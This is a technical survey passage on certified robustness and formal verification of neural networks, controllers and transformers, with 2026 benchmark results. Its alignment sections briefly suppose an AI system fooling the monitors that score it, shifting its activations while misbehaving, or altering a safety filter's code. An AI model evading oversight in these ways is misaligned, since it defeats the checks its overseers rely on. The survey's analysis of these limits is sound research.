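Training with tighter bounds can produce a network with lower certified robustness. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same network for handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. Training with intervals gave 86.8 percent certified robustness, and training with CROWN gave 70.2 percent, even though CROWN's linear bounds are usually much tighter than intervals. On a network trained in the ordinary way, CROWN certified far more than intervals did.

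The problem must be in gradient descent, which isn't finding the good weights, rather than in the bounds themselves. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one kind of bound is always at least as tight as another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images. Yet hBox, one of the methods they tested, did worse than intervals, at 83.7 percent, even though it is strictly tighter.

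They trace the failure to two properties of the tighter bounds. One is that some of these bounds can jump when the weights change only slightly. For a neuron with range [l, u], CROWN's rule of thumb puts a line of slope 0 under the ReLU if −l is at least u, and a line of slope 1 otherwise. If the range is [−1, 1], the slope is 0 and the lower limit on the output is 0. If a tiny change in the weights widens the range to [−1, 1.001], the slope becomes 1 and the lower limit drops to −1. Gradient descent relies on the local slope of the loss, which does not reflect the jump.

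The other property is sensitivity. Some tight bounds depend on the weights in complicated ways, so the loss surface curves sharply and a training step that looks good locally can increase the loss. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. The experiments support this explanation across several datasets and network designs, but they show only a correlation between the properties of the bounds and training results. Attempts to improve one property often made another worse, so the explanation hasn't led to an easy fix.

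### The mixed loss

Newer methods keep the intervals but use less of them. SABR finds a bad image with an attack and computes intervals only over a small box near it. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced, takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure interval training. In the example above, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.33, slightly more than the true worst case of 0.31, while α = 0.01 gives 0.27, slightly less. So the mixed loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case. It doesn't need to be, because a verifier supplies the proof after training. The loss only has to lead to weights that the verifier can handle. The verifier can use tight bounds and branch and bound, which would be impractical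 at every training step.

De Palma's 2026 paper adds distillation. The loss rewards the new network for computing internal features similar to those of a teacher, an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy (on unperturbed images) from 79.83 to 81.59 percent and certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 percent. Both figures rose even though verifiers could prove almost nothing about the teacher.

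### Accuracies in 2026

Most of this research uses one network design, CNN-7, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as seven convolutional and linear layers, all but the last followed by normalisation and a ReLU. Konstantin Kaulen trained CNN-7 networks and wider variants with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and slightly larger images than CIFAR-10.

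| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

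The timeouts make the first two rows hard to compare. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent. So the wide network may be more robust than the standard one but harder to verify.

Proofs also take a lot of computing time. The 2,994 timeouts in the table used 832 hours in total, almost five weeks on a single machine, and produced no certificates. Longer time limits seem to help little in comparing training methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the verification time for one set of MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which of them came out best.

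Kaulen and colleagues also give reasons to distrust small improvements. Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one choice of settings. When an automated search tuned four methods across the whole range, some older ones did much better than their published results. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best earlier result, and its certified accuracy was higher too.

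At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved. Plain interval training had a published certified accuracy of 34.97 percent in 2021, and the competition's MTL-IBP network reached 35.49 percent five years later. Standard accuracy rose by about 8 points over the same period, from 48.94 to 57.19 percent, so the newer methods have a better tradeoff. Certified accuracy has improved more on TinyImageNet, where Kaulen and colleagues obtained 30.67 percent with MTL-IBP. That is almost 3 points above the standard network in the table, with standard accuracy about 1.5 points lower.

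Many of the published figures are probably a little too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, the results were worse at both radii. The share of new images a verifier could certify is therefore likely to be lower than the published figures, though the existing certificates remain valid because each proof concerns a particular image.

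### Limiting how fast the output can change

Interval training makes a network easy to bound near its training images. Another approach limits the network's sensitivity to changes in any input. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K × d. Distance here usually means straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

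Each layer has its own limit. When two inputs x and x′ pass through a linear layer, the biases cancel and the outputs differ by W(x − x′). The length of that difference is at most ‖W‖ times the length of x − x′, where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is the most that W can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its limit is 1. Applying these facts one layer after another gives, for a network with L linear layers,

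‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖x − x′‖.

The product of the layer norms is therefore a valid K for the whole network.

A certified radius can be computed from the scores of a K-Lipschitz network. One score can fall while another rises, so their difference is √2K-Lipschitz. If the top label leads the runner-up by m, the runner-up can't catch up until the input has moved at least m/(√2K), and neither can any other label, because each starts at least as far behind. With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the network, whereas branch and bound takes minutes or hours.

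The usefulness of this bound depends on how tight the product is. In the toy network from earlier sections, both layers have norm √2, so the bound is 2, which is exactly how fast z = 2x₁ changes. The bound is looser if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. The two layers cancel out, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 and the bound exceeds a million.

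Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each has norm 1 and no layer stretches a direction that a later layer shrinks. Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is difficult. Earlier methods trained an unconstrained matrix and converted it to an orthogonal one at every step, which was slow, and most of the resulting networks were small.

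*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the orthogonal matrix directly, by multiplying it by a small rotation. The exact formula for the rotation is an infinite series, but a few terms suffice because the steps are small. The errors from omitting the other terms build up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

A network for images also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (with edges that wrap around) preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts, moving some channels by one position in each direction, and mixes the channels with the orthogonal matrices. It leaves out attention, the central component of transformers, because the Lipschitz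 constant of an attention layer is hard to control.

This design let Hu and colleagues train networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The two-billion-parameter version reached 57.0 percent standard accuracy and 41.2 percent certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A network of the same size, trained separately for radius 1, reached 41.0 percent standard accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy, compared with 14.2 percent certified accuracy at that radius for the earlier model they cite.

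The gain at the smaller radius is less impressive. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, had reached 40.7 percent with the help of synthetic training images. LipNeXt scored half a point higher without them, but it needed about 23 times as many parameters. In a separate experiment on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width, which makes it about 16 times larger, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. That is slightly under 2 points per doubling in size.

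More data may matter as much. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt without extra training images eventually lowered its certified accuracy even as its standard accuracy rose. With synthetic images added, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 percent standard accuracy and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

That 81.7 percent isn't comparable with CNN-7's 66.04 percent, because the radii 36/255 and 2/255 measure different kinds of change. The 36/255 radius limits the total change to the image. An attacker could change one number by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by only about two-thirds of a level each. CNN-7's certificate covers changes of up to two levels in every number at once. Lipschitz-limited designs also exist for this limit on each number, and De Palma notes that they do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at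 8/255.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from any existing one, called the base classifier, without needing the base classifier's weights. The smoothed classifier gives an image x the label that the base classifier is most likely to return when random noise is added to every pixel value of x. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

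Suppose the base classifier gives label A with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within the straight-line distance

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so 99 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(0.99), which is about 2.326. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

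The formula comes from the worst case for the base classifier. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all classifiers that give A with probability pA at the original image, the probability of A falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same argument, the probability of another label can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R, so A is certain to remain the most probable label at any smaller distance. In the example, both bounds are one half at r = R. No larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone, because the base classifier could be this worst case.

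For a neural network, however, nobody can compute pA exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which runs the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most 0.1 percent. If the bound exceeds one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound used for pA. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and the number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9.

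Unlike most statistical guarantees, this one holds even against an attacker, because the theorem covers every image within the radius, including any the attacker chooses. The guarantee can fail only if the person computing the certificate happens to draw unrepresentative noise samples.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. A system that relies on the guarantee must therefore use the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier many times on every image. Because a real system can count only a finite number of votes, its answer may occasionally differ from that of the ideal smoothed classifier in the theorem. Jovanović and colleagues consider the extra computation a reason not to use smoothing in some applications.

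In return, the method places no limit on the size or design of the network. The base classifier must recognise pictures through heavy noise, which normally means training it on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, which puts a separate noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, as a way to avoid training from scratch. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also hides more of the picture, so greater robustness again means lower accuracy.

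### Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable

De Palma compares distilled CNN-7 networks with their adversarially trained teachers. Because the networks have the same design, the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost in making robustness provable. The certified figures are for the first 500 test images.

| Images and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
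|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |

Training the teachers for robustness also lowered their accuracy somewhat, so the gap to a network not trained for robustness is larger. Among small networks, this gap can be modest. *Empirical Ablation and Ensemble Optimization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) reports 79.5 percent on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary baseline and 89.23 percent for a combination of its strongest models, and the accuracy of the competition's CNN-7 at 2/255 falls between the two. But large classifiers pretrained on other images exceed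 99 percent. On ImageNet, ordinary networks with under 100 million parameters exceed 80 percent, while LipNeXt reaches 57 percent with two billion.

Certified training lowered standard accuracy by 3 to 23 points, so a developer who wanted only a better classifier would have no reason to use it. That is reassuring for anyone worried about capability externalities, and it satisfies even Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard of almost no effect on general capability. The effect of the by-products on capability is less certain, since a technique for training orthogonal matrices stably could be useful elsewhere, and limits on layer norms have already been used in training language models.

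The case against certified training is that an inaccurate classifier is itself dangerous, and the table supports it. The adversarially trained networks did better than the certified ones both on ordinary images and under AutoAttack, so a proof is useful only if someone might find a much stronger attack. Even if a new attack fooled the adversarially trained network every time, the certified network would still make more mistakes overall at 2/255 unless attackers had tampered with at least 9 percent of the images. At 8/255 the threshold is 39 percent, and few cameras on cars face tampering at either rate.

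This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which favours the uncertified network. An attacker picks the mistakes that do the most harm, and a program that screens files for malware may receive many hostile inputs. In such uses, the certified network could be the better choice at the smaller radius. At 8/255, it gets almost half of ordinary images wrong, which would probably be unacceptable for any use.

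A system could also compute a Lipschitz certificate for each incoming image, which takes only one run of the network, and send the uncertified images to a person. If someone has altered a certified image by less than the radius, the original would have received the same label, because it also lies within the radius. The person would have to look at a great many images, however, because LipNeXt can certify so few at present. For most products the loss of accuracy still prevents adoption, so the method, though harmless, makes few systems safer.

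### Whether robustness to small pixel changes matters for alignment

These certificates don't directly address the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A certificate guarantees that small changes to an image won't change its label, but the label may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing the labels with human ones, but that comparison is possible only for test images. A system with harmful aims could likewise pursue them consistently under small perturbations. The certificates also cover small changes in brightness, which don't correspond to the way people reword requests to get dangerous instructions from a language model.

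The best case for certified training rests more on its method than on its use with images. *Pragmatic AI Safety* warned that a capable system might search for inputs that fool the networks scoring or monitoring it. Certified training is one of the few techniques that optimise a bound on the worst case and produce networks for which a verifier can prove that bound. A small example already exists in text, where the competition's sentence classifiers recognise, among other things, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Ladner and colleagues suggest that verified filters could screen the inputs to larger language systems.

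That reply succeeds only if someone finds a set of inputs that covers what an adversary can really do and is still small enough for a proof. The set is easy to define for photographs, but even the best networks lose much of their accuracy at 8/255. A monitor that reads a language model's internal activations also takes lists of numbers as input, so one could certify it within a radius in the same way. But the certificate would be of little use unless someone also showed that the model couldn't shift its activations further than that radius while misbehaving. Researchers have used pixel robustness to develop worst-case training, but so far it has contributed very little else to alignment.

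## Proving properties of controllers over a whole range of situations

A certificate for a controller can cover every situation of a given kind, whereas a robustness certificate for a photograph covers only the images close to it. A controller often receives just a few numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can use those numbers to define what it must never do. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

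### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, which together take less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

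Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a bad answer somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties that cover whole ranges of encounters. One of them requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the covered inputs are

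1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A counterexample is an input within these limits for which the score of "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value and repeatedly corrects a variable outside its limits, adjusting others so the equations still hold. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

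Reluplex can check, for example, whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, can output 0.5 or more. It starts with every variable at zero. The network's output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5 and, to keep the sum right, also raises the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still zero, which violates the ReLU constraint, so the program sets the input to 0.5. This input must equal x, so x also becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, so its output of zero is correct. All the constraints now hold, so the program has shown that the output can be 0.5 without considering the neurons' "on" and "off" cases separately.

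Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine which case applied to each of the others. On eight easy queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

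The property about an approaching intruder held for all 42 networks Katz and colleagues tested, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. Proving a property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. Another property did not hold, which confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested and that the developers planned to fix by retraining.

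These networks are now easy to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The first 45 results appear to cover the property about distant intruders, one for each network, and PyRAT proved each in under 3 seconds. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours, though on older hardware. SuperSimple, which never splits, settled only 92 of the 186, so even networks this small need some splitting.

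However, a proof about the advice does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. In the property above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even an immediate turn at the strongest advised rate, 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, so the advice is of the right kind but comes far too late to help. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether following the advice prevents collisions to future work.

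### Proofs about a feedback loop

Answering that question requires a proof about what happens after each advisory, when the aircraft turns and the network receives new inputs. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, distinguish properties of a single output from properties of such a feedback loop. Let x be the state of the system, π the controller, and f a model of the plant, meaning the aircraft, boiler or other thing under control. Then

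u = π(x) and x′ = f(x, u),

where u is the controller's action and x′ is the state one step later.

Engineers can sometimes prove something about every future step by checking only one step from every state. To do so, they need a suitable function of the state, which can be called a certificate function. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at a target. It has to satisfy two conditions:

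- V is zero at the target and positive at every other state.
- V(x′) < V(x) at every state except the target.

If V and the system are continuous, the state then approaches the target. The conditions need to hold only in a bounded region of the form V(x) ≤ c, which the state cannot leave because V never rises.

A barrier function B shows that the system never becomes unsafe. It has three conditions:

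- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(x′) ≤ 0 as well.

The system starts where B is zero or negative and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For example, let x be the deviation from a desired temperature, and suppose that it grows by half at each step unless the controller acts, so x′ = 1.5x + u. The heating and cooling can supply at most one unit in either direction. A network with two ReLUs computes the action:

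u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

This equals −x when x is between −1 and 1, and stays at full power outside that range. A candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = |x|. If x is between 0 and 1, then x′ = 0.5x, so V halves. If x is above 1, then x′ = 1.5x − 1, so V decreases only when x is below 2. Negative deviations behave the same way. So V is a valid Lyapunov function between −2 and 2, and the temperature returns to its target from anywhere in that range.

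Now suppose that deviations of more than 2.5 are unsafe. A deviation of 2.2 is safe, but even at full power it grows to 2.3, 2.45 and then 2.675. The barrier function B(x) = |x| − 1.9 excludes states like this, from which the system can't avoid becoming unsafe. From any deviation of at most 1.9, the next is at most 1.5 × 1.9 − 1 = 1.85, so a system that starts within 1.9 of the target stays there forever.

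### Training the controller and the certificate function together

For most real systems, nobody can guess a certificate function, so researchers train a neural network to be one. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner reduces a loss that measures how far the function violates the conditions on sampled states. For a Lyapunov function, the loss might include max(0, V(x′) − V(x)). The verifier then checks the conditions over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) applies such a loop to systems with no controller to design and to systems that need one. When a controller is needed, training can also change its weights.

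In the temperature example, the controller might start out too weak, with u = −0.4x. Then x′ = 1.1x, and the verifier might return x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.1. Training on this state strengthens the controller until V falls there. If the verifier checks the range from −3 to 3, it will still find x = 3, where the next state is 3.5 even at full power, so the region has to shrink because no training can fix that.

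Training can also shrink the safe region far more than necessary, because a function that declares very few states safe has few conditions to violate. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that the region sometimes disappeared. They added a term to the loss that encourages the network to include any acceptable state from which the system enters the safe region in one step. They also searched for counterexamples in large batches before starting the verifier, which finds only one at a time.

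Their benchmark, cersyve, was part of the 2026 competition. It covers control tasks with two to six state dimensions. Each network combines the certificate function with the controller and a model of the plant, so an ordinary verifier can check it. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples, in at most about a minute and a half each.

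A second benchmark, with six input dimensions, concerns a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs, while no other tool proved any. Each instance covers only a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so the 68 proofs together may not cover the whole region.

Six dimensions is few, but each one multiplies the number of pieces needed to cover the space, so the worst-case computation for a verifier typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues needed more than two hours to verify one fairly small network for a four-dimensional system. Counterexamples also become harder to find by sampling, because a region of bad states that spans a tenth of each axis fills 1 percent of a two-dimensional space but only a millionth of a six-dimensional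 one.

Sampling avoids exhaustive verification but gives a weaker guarantee, and it can still scale poorly with dimension. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), which trains certificate functions on samples, notes that the guarantees of an earlier method of this kind scale exponentially with the dimension of the sampled space.

### Following the system step by step

Reachability analysis, which needs no certificate function, starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered, usually a few seconds.

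Errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step. Suppose the temperature in the example starts within 0.1 of its target. The true deviation halves at each step, but interval arithmetic adds the ranges of 1.5x and u and ignores the cancellation between them, so its bound on the deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.25, 0.625, 1.56 and 3.34. After four steps it cannot rule out an unsafe temperature, although the true deviation is below 0.01. Practical tools account for much of the cancellation, which greatly reduces the error added at each step but doesn't remove it.

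The annual ARCH competition tests such tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. These are some of the results for three of the tools:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
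| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Not proved |

Results depend heavily on the choice of tool. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach verified the controller for these ranges by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces, which took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower. Training also matters, as it did for image classifiers. For the navigation task, CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one.

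Proofs are especially hard when a controller takes many short steps. In one task, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the property only for starting ranges cut to 40 percent of their width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original four-dimensional volume. In a spacecraft docking task, simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew explosively. No tool has solved that task for the full starting set, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute mainly to the task's nonlinear safety limit. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became considerably faster on several of them.

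With a Lyapunov or barrier function, the verifier checks only one step, so errors don't accumulate and the guarantee has no time limit. But someone has to find the function first, and the verifier has to check that step over the whole region. Reachability analysis is therefore more practical when the starting set is small and the task is short.

### Why the analogy with alignment is limited

All these proofs depend on a model of the plant. If temperature deviations actually grow by 60 percent per step instead of 50, a deviation of 1.9 becomes 2.04, then 2.26, then 2.62, which is unsafe, although the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can allow for some error by proving the property for every disturbance up to a certain size (0.05 per step for the barrier in the example), but they still need to know how large the disturbances can be. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, a small trained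 network replaces the true equations of motion, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if that network is accurate enough.

Even a minor assumption can reverse a result. In ARCH's single-pendulum task, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a violation.

A pilot's behaviour is harder to model than a pendulum's. VerticalCAS, another benchmark in the ARCH competition, is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot when to climb or descend. The aircraft is descending towards the altitude of an intruder about 130 feet below, and has to keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range of accelerations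 that the advice allows. They found a violation if the pilot always chooses the allowed acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

Specifications can also be wrong. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. Fink and colleagues explain that safety engineers, control engineers and experts in formal methods must work together to specify a controller, but they use different concepts and often need several attempts to agree.

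A general-purpose AI system is a much harder case. Its environment includes the people it talks to and the software it changes, and nobody has a model of these accurate enough for a proof. The unsafe set is also hard to define. No one knows how to express deception or manipulation as inequalities between measurable quantities, as an engineer can for two aircraft coming within 100 feet of each other. Some researchers propose extending this pattern of proof to advanced AI, which needs an answer to both problems.

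These methods could be useful when a capable AI system controls a well-understood machine. Yang and colleagues mention safety filters, which use a certificate function to monitor a controller's actions. In the temperature example, a filter could replace any action that would take the deviation beyond 1.9. The guarantee would hold however large or untrustworthy the controller was, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. But the guarantee would cover only the temperature. If the AI system could also send messages or change the filter's code, the proof wouldn't protect against that.

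### Aircraft, power grids and the effect on capability

Proofs of this kind could bring neural networks into industries that now exclude them. For ACAS Xu, a network would use much less memory than the table and give roughly as good advice. Electricity grids are another candidate. One benchmark in the verification competition uses networks that predict how much power each generator should produce. The specifications limit how far a prediction can violate constraints such as the capacity of transmission lines and the balance of power at each point in the grid. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 instances, 62 of them with proofs. But these specifications cover only changes around particular patterns of demand, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes don't exactly match physical laws.

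A proof may not be enough to get a network approved. Fink and colleagues say that the process industry's functional safety standard, IEC 61511, makes no provision for neural networks in safety systems. They add that a few newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, address machine learning and recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. So proofs seem likely to help with approval in some industries, but it is unclear how much they have helped so far.

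Wider use of such controllers would have little effect on general AI capability. The ACAS Xu networks only imitate an existing table. Training a controller together with a certificate function can improve the controller, but only at its one task. The methods also rely on a small state space and a known plant, and a language model has neither. The companies that would profit most make aircraft and industrial equipment, so the extra revenue is unlikely to pay for more powerful general-purpose models. Of the methods covered so far, this one has the clearest practical safety benefit and the least risk of raising capability, though it would mostly prevent ordinary accidents.

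## Bounding transformers and text classifiers

Most language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks covered so far. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which is easy to bound. A transformer also multiplies computed quantities by each other, so uncertainty in either quantity widens the range of their product. Researchers have proved robustness for transformers with up to six layers, and for small classifiers that read a transformer's output. These results are still far from a proof about a modern language model.

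### What makes attention hard to bound

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer computes three new lists from each token, called its query, key and value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key: the layer multiplies matching entries, adds the results and rescales the sum by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

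aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The layer's output for a token is the average of all the values, using these weights.

The products cause the first difficulty. Suppose one entry of a query is q = 1 + x and the matching entry of a key is k = 1 − x, where x lies in [−1, 1]. Both q and k lie in [0, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their product in [0, 4]. But the product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. Linear expressions solved this problem for sums because shared terms cancelled. A product isn't linear, so a verifier has to approximate it before shared terms can cancel.

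Softmax makes every attention weight depend on every score, and bounding each weight separately ignores that they add up to 1. Normalisation is also hard to bound. Most transformers subtract the mean of a token's numbers and divide by their standard deviation, so the verifier has to bound a quotient of two related quantities. For example, if x is between 0.1 and 2, x/x is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and gives a range from 0.05 to 20. Researchers often avoid this problem by changing the network.

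### Tighter bounds on products

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the standard linear method in 2020. It places one plane above each product and another below it. If q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k lies in [k_L, k_U], then

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U.

This is sound because the right side exceeds the left by (q − q_L)(k_U − k), and neither factor is negative. The gap can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both widths quadruples the worst error. Loose bounds from one layer become wide ranges for the next layer's queries and keys, which is one reason errors grow quickly with depth.

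Swapping the roles of the two ranges gives another valid plane, k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L. In the example, the two planes are 2q and 2k, and each gives an upper bound of 4 on the product. Their average is q + k, which always equals 2 because x cancels. Averaging therefore halves the bound, though it is still above the true maximum of 1.

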